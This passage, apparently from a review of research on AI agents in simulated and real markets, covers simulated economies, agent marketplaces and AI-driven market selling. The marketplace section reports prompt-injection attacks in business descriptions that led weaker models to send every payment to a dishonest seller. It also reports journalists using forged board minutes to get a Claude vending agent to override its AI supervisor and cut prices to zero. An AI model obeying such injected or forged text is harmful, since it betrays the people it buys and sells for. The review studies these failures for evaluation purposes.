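| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Revenue rose because more businesses made sales and each sold more. The differences in wages and repricing were small enough to be due to chance. Wages fell from 90 to 20 percent of revenue.

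The residents' spending did not grow either. Tourists spent 87,639 rupees in the quiet runs and 1,133,633 in the busy ones. Subtracting these amounts from revenue leaves about 202,000 and 203,000 rupees, so nearly all the extra revenue came from tourists. This money stayed with the businesses in the simulated town. In a real resort, busy owners would probably have to hire more staff or raise wages, and the staff would spend some of their extra income locally.

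Owners could have changed this, but agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues can't tell how much of this reflects the agents' judgement and how much results from starting every business with a complete menu of prices. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not test the reminder. This is a serious gap because a few words in a prompt had a large effect on prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

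### A cash grant that nobody spent

Regmi and colleagues also tried direct cash grants, giving 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen residents one day into the run. When the run ended 13 days later, the recipients still held 96.7 percent of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other residents, or 4 percent of the grant, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

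Regmi and colleagues contrast this with human households, which typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears. One of the studies behind the human range, on the US tax rebates of 2001, measured spending over three months. At the same pace, the agents would have spent about 23 percent of the grant in that time. A longer run with a grant could show whether their spending falls within the human range.

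The length of the run also clearly affected whether rich residents stayed rich. The researchers measured this by comparing the order of wealth at the start and end of each run. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order did not change.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Residents who moved to another fifth of the ranking | Gini index at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
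| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

If wealth were reshuffled at random, 80 percent of residents would move to a different fifth of the wealth ranking. After two weeks, when most studies of simulated societies stop, the ranking seemed almost fixed. It had clearly changed more after 26 weeks, but that result comes from a single run. The four 12-week runs are better evidence, because the ranking changed more in each of them than in any two-week run.

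### Changing the model and deleting the memory

When the researchers replaced Qwen with another language model, gpt-oss-20b, all eight outcomes they compared changed. Median wealth fell by 23 percent, and 62 percent more residents moved to another fifth of the wealth ranking. Each outcome moved in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs. Some of this may reflect errors rather than different economic choices, since failed economic actions more than doubled with the new model. A third model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, made errors that stopped every run within four simulated hours.

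Deleting the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but the researchers had only six matched pairs for this comparison. At the usual standard of significance, their test could detect a change only if all six pairs moved in the same direction, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the main experiments, they planned 30 runs per condition with different random starting points but ended up with nine.

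### Tuning the parts of a market together

If a simulated town fails in this way, a designer could fix its rules one at a time or choose several together. In a November 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts on whether a dataset will come out within 12 days. A contract's price serves as a forecast. Strong agents trade for ten principals, weaker agents trade for another ten, and ten slower traders have no agents.

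A sponsor with a fixed budget pays for a monitor that looks for evidence, a market maker, and a reviewer who settles the contracts. An exchange sets the trading rule. The market's score, $J$, is the total reduction in squared error from the starting estimates to the final prices, minus 0.5 for each contract settled wrongly. For example, if a contract on whether a dataset will be released starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.8, and the dataset is released, the gain is $0.25 - 0.04 = 0.21$. The penalty for one wrong settlement is more than twice that gain.

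In the separate design, each part of the market had its own target, of the kind a company might set its teams for a quarter. The monitor maximised its number of reports, the market maker minimised its losses, the reviewer prepared for contracts with no evidence, and the exchange maximised trading volume. In the joint design, the researchers chose all the settings together to maximise $J$. The score rose from 2.62 to 4.69 (79 percent), and the joint design won in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

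The main prediction that Chen and colleagues recorded in advance about the source of this gain failed. The gain from tuning monitoring and review together fell from 3.0 to −0.3 as evidence became more useful for settling contracts. They had expected it to be largest when evidence was most useful, because good evidence would reduce the need for review. But a reviewer who had prepared for the worst case also benefited from evidence when it arrived, so there was little left to gain from coordinating the two.

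The gain came from the trading rule instead. The joint design used batch auctions, which Budish and his co-authors proposed for stock exchanges. These auctions stopped agents from trading ahead of the slower traders, whose average result went from a loss of 3.4 to a profit of 9.2. With continuous trading, the joint design scored only 2.53, slightly less than the separate one. Much of the 79 percent therefore depends on assuming that an exchange left to itself would choose continuous trading, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. An exchange that already held batch auctions would probably gain much less from joint design.

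The simulation more firmly supports a more modest claim, that testing one improvement alone can be misleading about its value. An ideal market maker added 0.37 to the score when introduced first and nothing when introduced last. Better evidence added 0.09 when introduced first and 0.33 when introduced last, presumably because evidence can't improve prices much until traders can act on it.

In six more worlds, two Claude models read simulated news reports and estimated the probabilities on which the agents traded. Batch trading raised the score in all six, as it had before, but it no longer protected the slower traders, whose profits fell slightly. The Claude models' estimates were more moderate than those of the simpler agents, so the agents had less opportunity to trade far ahead of others. A regulator who relied on the first simulation would have correctly predicted the effect on price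 accuracy but not who benefited.

### The argument over validation

An internally consistent simulation can still be a poor guide to a real economy. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language models played interacting people. About half compared some of their results with outside data or used another objective external test. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and in some studies a language model did the judging.

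Larooij and Törnberg suggest that researchers should, at a minimum, test the mechanism or outcome that the simulation is meant to explain, compare it with data from people, and repeat their runs to see whether the results hold. The two argue that language models make such validation harder than it was with older simulations. Nobody can fully explain a model's choices, and its portrayals of social groups are often stereotypes. Its training data may also include the research that its behaviour seems to confirm. For instance, an economy of language models that reproduces a past recession at the right time may be drawing on articles about that recession.

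Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite a test in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in the results of 70 US experiments, after adjustment for measurement error. In another test, simulations of 1,052 people, based on long interviews, predicted their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues conclude that such simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where missing an interesting possibility is often worse than raising a false one.

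The two papers mostly discuss different evidence. Larooij and Törnberg left out studies of people who answer questions alone, including the one with 1,052 interviews, because they wanted to know whether simulated groups behave like real ones, which accurate individual answers don't guarantee. Anthis and colleagues themselves describe a game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 points and win a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

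Too little variety among simulated agents can change the forecast for a whole market. For example, a simulation of Ethereum with nearly identical users could predict swings in the base fee that would not happen with real users.

Regmi and colleagues present their accounts as an answer to Larooij and Törnberg. The accounts rule out bookkeeping errors, which have produced false findings in older simulations, but they show only that the simulated money adds up. Larooij and Törnberg regard such checks as evidence that a model works as its designers intended, not that it resembles the world. The comparison with human spending is closer to what they ask for, but the town's spending matched it poorly, at least over two weeks.

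### What a simulation can support

The most useful experiments are also the hardest to validate. *SocioVerse2* (2026) notes that a "what if" result cannot be compared with real data, because the alternative policy never happened. Researchers can still test a simulation on past policy changes that its language model has not read about, but there are few of these. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends stating the conditions under which a conclusion holds. For the town study, these would include the language model, the starting menus and the length of the run.

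Rerunning a simulation with a different kind of decision-maker takes little effort and can expose weak results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated AI developers and the benchmarks that rank them, once with planners that followed simple rules and once with language models. The main effect had the same direction under both on 12 of 13 benchmarks. But in one small comparison, market concentration moved in opposite directions under the two kinds of planner, so the simulation offers little guidance on concentration.

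Researchers can also mistake effects of the simulated environment for the agents' own behaviour, as *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns. In Regmi and colleagues' town, 97 percent of Qwen's invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. Someone who saw only the conversation records might conclude the agents were unsociable. The limit may have affected the economy too, since workers who can hardly talk to their employers have little chance to ask for a raise.

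Some of these problems are smaller when the aim is to forecast an economy of AI agents rather than of people. The simulated agents then don't need to resemble humans, and can be the same programs that will trade in the real market. But they still need realistic instructions from their principals, and researchers have to repeat the simulation whenever a company changes the underlying model. Researchers can check such forecasts against data from live markets with real agents and owners.

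## Markets where AI agents buy and sell for people

Since 2025, researchers have built small markets in which an AI agent represents each buyer and seller. Microsoft simulated such a market with invented restaurants and customers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran two in which agents traded its employees' real belongings. The agents usually found partners and closed deals without help, but they were worse at comparing offers. Some people also got worse prices than others because of the model their agent used, and they apparently didn't notice.

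### From search to payment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft. In one example, a customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent, which runs on a language model, works in four steps.

1. It searches a directory, which returns the names and short descriptions of restaurants.
2. It writes to some of them to ask about dishes, prices and seating.
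3. The restaurants' agents answer, and can send a proposal that lists the items and the price.
4. It accepts a proposal by paying for it.

At the start, the customer's agent doesn't know which restaurants can fill the order or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a parallel version replaces the restaurants with contractors.

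The researchers score each purchase as

$$\text{utility} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price}.$$

The value is twice the average price of the dishes the customer wants. Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who gets them for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. A customer whose agent pays $10 at a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses. It leaves out the restaurants' profits, so a higher price counts as a loss even though the restaurant receives the money.

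Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules, such as picking the cheapest restaurant that has the right dishes. Agents on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat that rule even when they had to write their own search queries, because they could ask about seating and music. When the directory gave each agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Results varied more among open models. GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o with restaurants, while agents on Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

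### More options, worse choices

The near-optimal result depended on the short list. When the ordinary search returned 100 results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may understate what the model could do.)

The market's design explains part of this. For each customer in the larger market, the researchers generated three businesses based on the dishes that customer wanted, and they ensured that no customer's order was contained in another's. Most of the other 297 restaurants were therefore a poor fit for that customer. A longer list mainly tested whether an agent could ignore bad options, whereas in a real city it would also contain some better ones.

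Most of Microsoft's agents wrote to only a few restaurants, however many they could choose from, though they could have compared dozens of offers as comparison sites do. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every restaurant, but this wider search did not lead to better results.

### A race to answer first

The agents also had a strong first-proposal bias, tending to accept whichever offer arrived first. Across all models, the first proposal won 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third seldom won. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 with contractors.

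Taking the first offer harms a customer only when a better one arrives later, so these percentages don't measure the harm to customers. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is one reason long lists lowered welfare, because agents that contacted unsuitable restaurants were more likely to get a poor proposal first.

The bias toward the fastest reply pushes sellers to compete on speed rather than price. Suppose three restaurants each charge $12 for a dish that costs them $8 to make. Of every 100 orders, the fastest to reply gets 90 and the others get five each, so the fastest earns $360 and the others $20. If a slow restaurant cuts its price to $11 and still gets only five orders, its profit falls to $15. But it would gain by spending up to $340 to become the fastest. If all three invest in faster systems, they end up where they started, having spent money without improving the food.

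If every buyer in IBM's market checked only one price, all five sellers would charge what a cartel would, even without colluding. Microsoft's agents knew the average price of the dishes they wanted, which might limit how much a restaurant that responded quickly could overcharge.

This race is still a forecast. The businesses in the simulation did not learn from earlier sales, so none invested in speed or raised prices. But the forecast has good precedents in the races among booksellers' pricing programs and high-frequency traders. It also fits a more general warning in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that harmless quirks of single agents might add up to unwanted results for everyone. The quirk here is accepting the first decent offer, which is sensible for one busy shopper.

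### Fake awards and forged minutes

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, some invented enthusiastic reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which hides commands to the customer's agent in text it reads as information. One description contained a fake system instruction to always choose that restaurant.

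Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to manipulation by dishonest businesses, such as fake awards, fake reviews and prompt injection. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly resistant, although a stronger injection, which announced an emergency at competing restaurants, had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often led agents to send every payment to the dishonest business. The fake awards and reviews also influenced the small models.

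These tests used fixed descriptions, but an agent that can ignore a false advertisement may still give in to a customer who keeps trying. In late 2025, nearly 70 journalists at The Wall Street Journal dealt with Claudius, a Claude agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they twice got it to cut all its prices to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged board minutes that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which the office gave away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

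### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without asking the employees to approve anything.

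Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees did not know which until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls to exchange.

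Opus, the better model, got better prices than Haiku. A broken folding bike went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. Anthropic measured the typical effect by comparing prices for the same item across the four markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is at least a fifth of the $12 median price. The effects may be somewhat overstated if Opus was also better at choosing which deals to pursue.

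These two advantages almost cancel when both sides have them. Anthropic estimates that an item sold by one Opus agent to another would fetch only 23 cents more than the same item sold by one Haiku agent to another. If only one person upgrades from Haiku to Opus, that person gains about $2.50 per deal. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Stronger agents may find trades that would otherwise not happen, or they may only take trades from weaker agents.

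Participants' instructions to their agents made less difference than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for this, Anthropic found that the instruction had no significant effect on sale prices. Buyers who gave this instruction did not pay less either.

### Why the survey missed the gap

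Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. A company that relied on this survey would conclude that the two models served people equally well.

A person judging a single deal has little to compare it with. Someone whose agent sells a broken bike for $38 doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. Average ratings can also hide unfairness when the scale runs from favouring one side to favouring the other, because a deal that favours the buyer and one that favours the seller can average out to 4, the midpoint.

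People did somewhat better when they could compare. The survey showed them their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and the other 11 preferred Haiku. This split could easily be chance, but the survey could also easily have missed a moderate preference. With so few people, the usual test would have found a difference only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

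The sample limits how far these results apply. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues using $100 they had been given. People spending their own money with strangers might check prices more carefully, but strangers' agents would probably bargain harder, which could widen the price gap.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Users can easily notice saved effort, and 46 percent of those asked in Project Deal said they would pay for such a service, but they could not easily notice lost dollars. A product team rewarded for satisfaction and low running costs would therefore have a reason to give people a smaller model, even if it got them worse deals.

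### Project Swap

Agents can also fail because they don't know what their principals want. In Project Deal, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment by Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, measured how much this kind of ignorance worsens results. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor.

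Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare the person's actual preferences with the agent's estimate of them. The agents put 61 percent of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, or about 27, where guessing would get 22 or 23. This is much closer to guessing than to a perfect score, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short chat.

People didn't get the books they would have liked most, mainly because their agents represented their preferences poorly. Chen and colleagues cite the results for all 201 participants, who ended at 0.55 on a scale based on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. They attribute 85 percent of this shortfall to poorly represented preferences. By that accounting, agents that knew the participants' tastes perfectly would have raised the result to about 0.84, while perfect trading with the same poor knowledge would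 have raised it only to about 0.60.

Anthropic then reran the trading floors dozens of times with other models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did. This may not hold for every market, since the prompt's wording had a large effect in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment.

### What agents should know about each other

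An agent that represents its principal well may need to know things it should keep from the other side. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs both figures to know when to walk away. If the seller's agent learned the buyer's limit, it could ask for nearly $1,000.

Extra information can hurt a participant in a market because it also changes what the others demand, even though it can't hurt a person deciding alone, who can ignore it. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with ten language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They told every agent to maximise its own gain and varied only what it knew about the others.

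One test was a double auction, in which three buyers each submit a bid and three sellers each submit an asking price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and the auction stops at the first pair whose bid is too low.

Suppose an item is worth $90, $70 and $50 to three buyers, and costs three sellers $20, $40 and $60 to provide. The best outcome is two trades, with gains of $70 and $30. Now suppose everyone knows these figures. The $90 buyer knows that one seller would accept little more than $20, and bids only $45. That seller knows the item is worth $90 to the buyer, and asks for $65. The others stay close to their true values, so the $70 buyer bids $68 and the $40 seller asks for $42. These two trade and gain $30. None of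 the remaining bids meets a remaining asking price, so the $90 buyer and the $20 seller, who had the most to gain, get nothing.

Similar losses occurred in the experiment with some models but not others. In the "rankings" condition, agents knew only the order of the other side's values or costs. In the other test shown below, two agents exchanged quantities of two goods. The figures are shares of the highest possible total gain.

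| Market | Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange of two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |

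In the exchange of goods, models that did badly with rankings did better with exact values, while those that did well with rankings did worse. This is partly because a model already at 97.7 percent has little room to improve. But several models also used the extra detail to make what Erdogan and colleagues call extractive counteroffers, which raise an agent's own gain while lowering the total. For example, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents given rankings swapped two units of each good, the best possible trade. With exact values, one of them gave up only one unit for two, which increased its own gain but reduced the total by a quarter.

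The third test was a negotiation over a single item, where the price only determines how the buyer and seller split a fixed gain. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agents fail to agree. If the item is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $40, a price of $60 scores 1 and a price of $75 scores about 0.44. In negotiations of up to six messages, Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 when agents learned each other's exact value or cost instead of only whether a deal was possible, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

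### Which weaknesses better models removed

Some failures in Microsoft's market were already limited to older or smaller models in 2025. Given a list of three identical restaurants, agents running Qwen3-4B chose the third 57 percent of the time, while agents running the leading models chose almost evenly among the three. False advertising fooled GPT-4o but mostly not GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

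First-proposal bias did not follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, yet in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time. This suggests that resisting deception and patiently comparing offers are separate skills, and that progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the other.

The models from late 2026 are good at finding trades, at least in small markets. In the double auction, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 achieved about 95 percent or more of the possible gains when they had only rankings, but lost a third of the gains when they knew exactly how much they could demand. Newer models did not always handle exact values better. In the exchange of goods, exact values helped Grok 4.3 but hurt Grok 4.7. In the negotiation over price, they lowered GPT-5.1's score but raised GPT-6 Sol's.

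### Better agents or better rules

When agents mainly need to find out who wants what, as in the book swap, improving the agents is more promising. A longer interview or a record of past purchases could help them learn their principals' tastes. Agents could also ask their principals before paying, which would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people involved in this way, particularly for important purchases, though this makes using an agent less convenient.

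When agents mainly compete over how to divide a gain, smarter agents may only compete harder, and the market's rules matter more. In the double auctions, withholding exact values raised total gains by about half with Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, without changing the models. A marketplace could also give exact values to a neutral mediator, which would propose a deal without revealing them. This would require everyone to trust the mediator, and would give their agents a reason to lie to it.

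A marketplace could also weaken the advantage of answering first by holding all proposals for thirty seconds and delivering them together, as in a batch auction. A restaurant would then gain nothing by replying in one second instead of twenty. Since the leading models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results, they might compare proposals more fairly if they arrived together, though small models might favour whichever proposal was listed third.

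*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) argues that allocation rules are the missing part of the technology for trade between agents. Agents can already find sellers and pay them through new protocols, but the protocols don't determine who should get something that several agents want. Aldridge asks whether a market can allocate scarce goods well without making people reveal everything they know and want. She notes that new technology changes how much markets lose to the old theoretical limits but does not remove those limits.

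Rules can also change how much people gain from having a better agent, but a rule that narrows this gap can make the market less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' simulated prediction market, the sponsor could pay the monitor either for new evidence or for each report. With payment for new evidence, people whose agents ran on Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 more per run than people whose agents ran on Haiku. With payment per report, the gap was only 2.9, which could be due to chance. But in a larger set of runs with simpler agents, payment per report nearly tripled the number of contracts that the market settled wrongly.

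Chen and colleagues concede that testing and certifying agents would fix many failures without new rules. They also point out that better reasoning can shrink a market. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they rationally offer only an average price, so owners of good cars refuse to sell. More capable agents on both sides would reach that result faster, unless the market had a way to verify quality.

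### Competing for agents' attention

Whoever runs the search has the most power over Microsoft's market, because the agents did best when they saw only a few good options. A short list helps customers only if the operator chooses it in their interest. An operator with a quarterly revenue target could instead sell the three places on the list, and sellers would pay well for them because agents rarely look further.

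Sellers would also adapt their descriptions, prices and response times to whatever agents pick. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic warns that optimising for agents' attention could become a powerful tool without making people better off, much as happened when online shops learned to compete for human attention. Google found that people learn to ignore bad ads, but a shopping agent may keep choosing from a poor list. The operator would then see steady sales and the customer would see a completed order at a reasonable-looking price, so neither may notice the problem.

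## AI advisers and traders that may all sell at once

A shopping agent's bad purchase mostly harms its owner, but an agent that manages savings can also harm strangers, because selling shares lowers their price for everyone who holds them. This problem long predates AI. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that by October 1987, US investors were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with portfolio insurance, which used formulas that sold shares as prices fell. On 19 October, share prices fell by more than 20 percent, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling.

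### How a protective rule deepens a fall

Suppose an investor has $100 and never wants to end up with less than $80. Under a typical formula, the investor holds three times the $20 above this floor in shares ($60) and keeps the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth $54 and the investor has $94, which is $14 above the floor. The formula now allows only $42 in shares, so the investor sells $12 worth. As long as prices never drop by more than a third between trades, the investor keeps at least $80.

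Now suppose many investors follow this formula and together own $60 billion in shares. Each 1 percent fall makes them sell $1.2 billion. If sales of $2.4 billion lower prices by 1 percent, an initial fall of 4 percent leads to a further fall of 2 percent, then 1 percent, and so on, for a total of 8 percent. In general,

$$\text{total fall} = \frac{\text{initial fall}}{1-\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ (kappa) is the further fall that each 1 percent fall sets off, here 0.5. If the investors owned $96 billion in shares, $\kappa$ would be 0.8 and the total fall 20 percent. At $120 billion, $\kappa$ reaches 1, and in this simple model the selling never stops. The formula protects one investor well, but it takes no account of how many others will be selling at the same time.

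### A simulation of AI-managed savings

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI agents managing many people's savings. Each client's agent divides the client's money between cash and shares in 20 companies. The agent predicts which shares will do well, chooses a target portfolio, checks its risk and trades.

Two automatic rules control the risk.

- Half of the agents have a volatility target, and sell when prices start to swing more. If a client normally holds 60 percent in shares and the portfolio's volatility rises to twice its target, the agent cuts the holding to 30 percent.
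- Three in ten agents have a loss limit. They halve the client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15 percent from its peak.

The agents check these rules every day but update their views only when clients talk to them, which happens more often after large market moves. Price changes follow a square-root law, so four times as much selling doubles the price drop.

For share prices, Kohli used the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The simulated agents run on models from a few providers. The largest provider has 80.5 percent of clients, the same as one company's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Nobody knows how much of the stock market AI agents will manage, so Kohli tried values between 1 and 15 percent.

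The main measure is how far the agents' own trading lowers the market in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. This fall was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. The fall was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the fall with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. That ratio is uncertain because Kohli ran only three simulations for each comparison.

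Ordinary measures of risk would not show the danger. Annual volatility was 19.7 percent with agents managing 15 percent of the market and 19.5 percent without them.

### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also replayed seven periods of market stress with the agents included. The table shows how many percentage points the agents added to the fall from peak to trough. The last column shows the results with a package of remedies, described below, in place.

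| Period | Fall without agents | Added by agents with 5% of the market | Added by agents with 10% | Added by agents with 10%, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
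| 2020 Covid-19 crash | 39.7% | 6.1 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The agents did the most damage in the fast crash of 2020. In 2008 and 2022 they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point, so they did not make the final fall deeper.

The 2020 figure may be too high as a forecast. Real prices that year already reflected selling by funds with volatility targets, and the simulation adds the agents' sales to that selling. If AI advisers replaced some of those funds, they would add less new selling than the simulation assumes.

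### Crowded shares and market-wide selling

In Kohli's simulation, agents that use the same model buy and sell the same stocks together, while agents that use the same automatic risk rules sell stocks across the whole market at once. People often treat these two dangers as one.

Shared models make a large number of agents act like very few investors. The number of independent views among them is

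$$N = \frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho + (1-\rho)H]}.$$

Here $h$ is the part of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, $\rho$ (rho) measures how far different companies' models agree, and $H$ is the Herfindahl index of the providers' shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 1. With Kohli's values of $h = 0.4$, $\rho = 0.48$ and $H = 0.66$, $N$ is about 2, even if there are millions of clients. If the clients were spread over a huge number of equal providers, $H$ would be close to zero, but $N$ would still be only 3.5.

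Yet dividing clients among ten equal providers left the worst market-wide falls almost unchanged. An agent that prefers one share to another buys the first and sells the second, so shared views mostly raise some prices and lower others. When Kohli gave the agents stronger views, the worst moves in shares relative to the market grew from 3.3 to 4.5 percent, while the worst market-wide falls stayed at about 1.9 percent. Under a risk rule, by contrast, an agent sells some of everything, whichever company built its model.

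Spreading clients more evenly across providers limited the market's fall when one provider's model failed. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The market fell by 1.05 percent when the error affected only the dominant provider, compared with 0.19 percent when it affected one of ten equal providers. When it affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of how the clients were divided.

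This test also shows how much the main result depends on what the agents disagree about. In normal times, Kohli's agents mostly disagree about which shares to hold. If real models often came to the same wrong conclusion about the whole market, their shared views would cause market-wide selling too.

### The fragility index

Regulators can't see every agent's settings, so Kohli built a warning measure, the fragility index, from quantities they could obtain:

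$$\text{index} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{Y\sigma\sqrt{s}}{1-\kappa}.$$

$Y$ measures how strongly trades move prices, $\sigma$ is the market's daily volatility, and $s$ is the typical size of the agents' combined net trading as a share of daily volume. As in the 1987 example, $\kappa$ measures how strongly selling triggers more selling. With $Y = 1$, $\sigma = 1.2$ percent, $s = 4$ percent and $\kappa = 0.05$, the index is about 25. If $s$ rises to 16 percent, the index doubles. A regression then converts the index into a forecast of the worst falls.

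Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with widely different settings, using the first half of each run to forecast the second. In the 80 economies held back for the test, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in the worst falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23 percent, and the concentration of providers explained none. The index did equally well without $\kappa$.

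The test favours the index, because prices in the simulated economies follow the same square-root law as the formula. In a real market, regulators would have to re-estimate the link between the index and losses. They would also need the agents' combined trades across all platforms. Kohli suggests that each platform report only a total, with random noise added for privacy. With ten million clients, the noise would hardly affect the result.

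### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested each remedy with agents managing 5 percent of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's views | Up to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Varied risk-rule settings | −52% |
| A cap on agents' trading under stress | −35% |
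| Spread trades, varied settings and the cap together | −63% |

When the agents' combined trading passes 20 percent of daily volume, the cap limits it to 10 percent. The cap took effect on about 15 percent of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1 percent in the full package, because the other two measures had already prevented most of the rush. The package had no measurable cost to clients and reduced the worst falls by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

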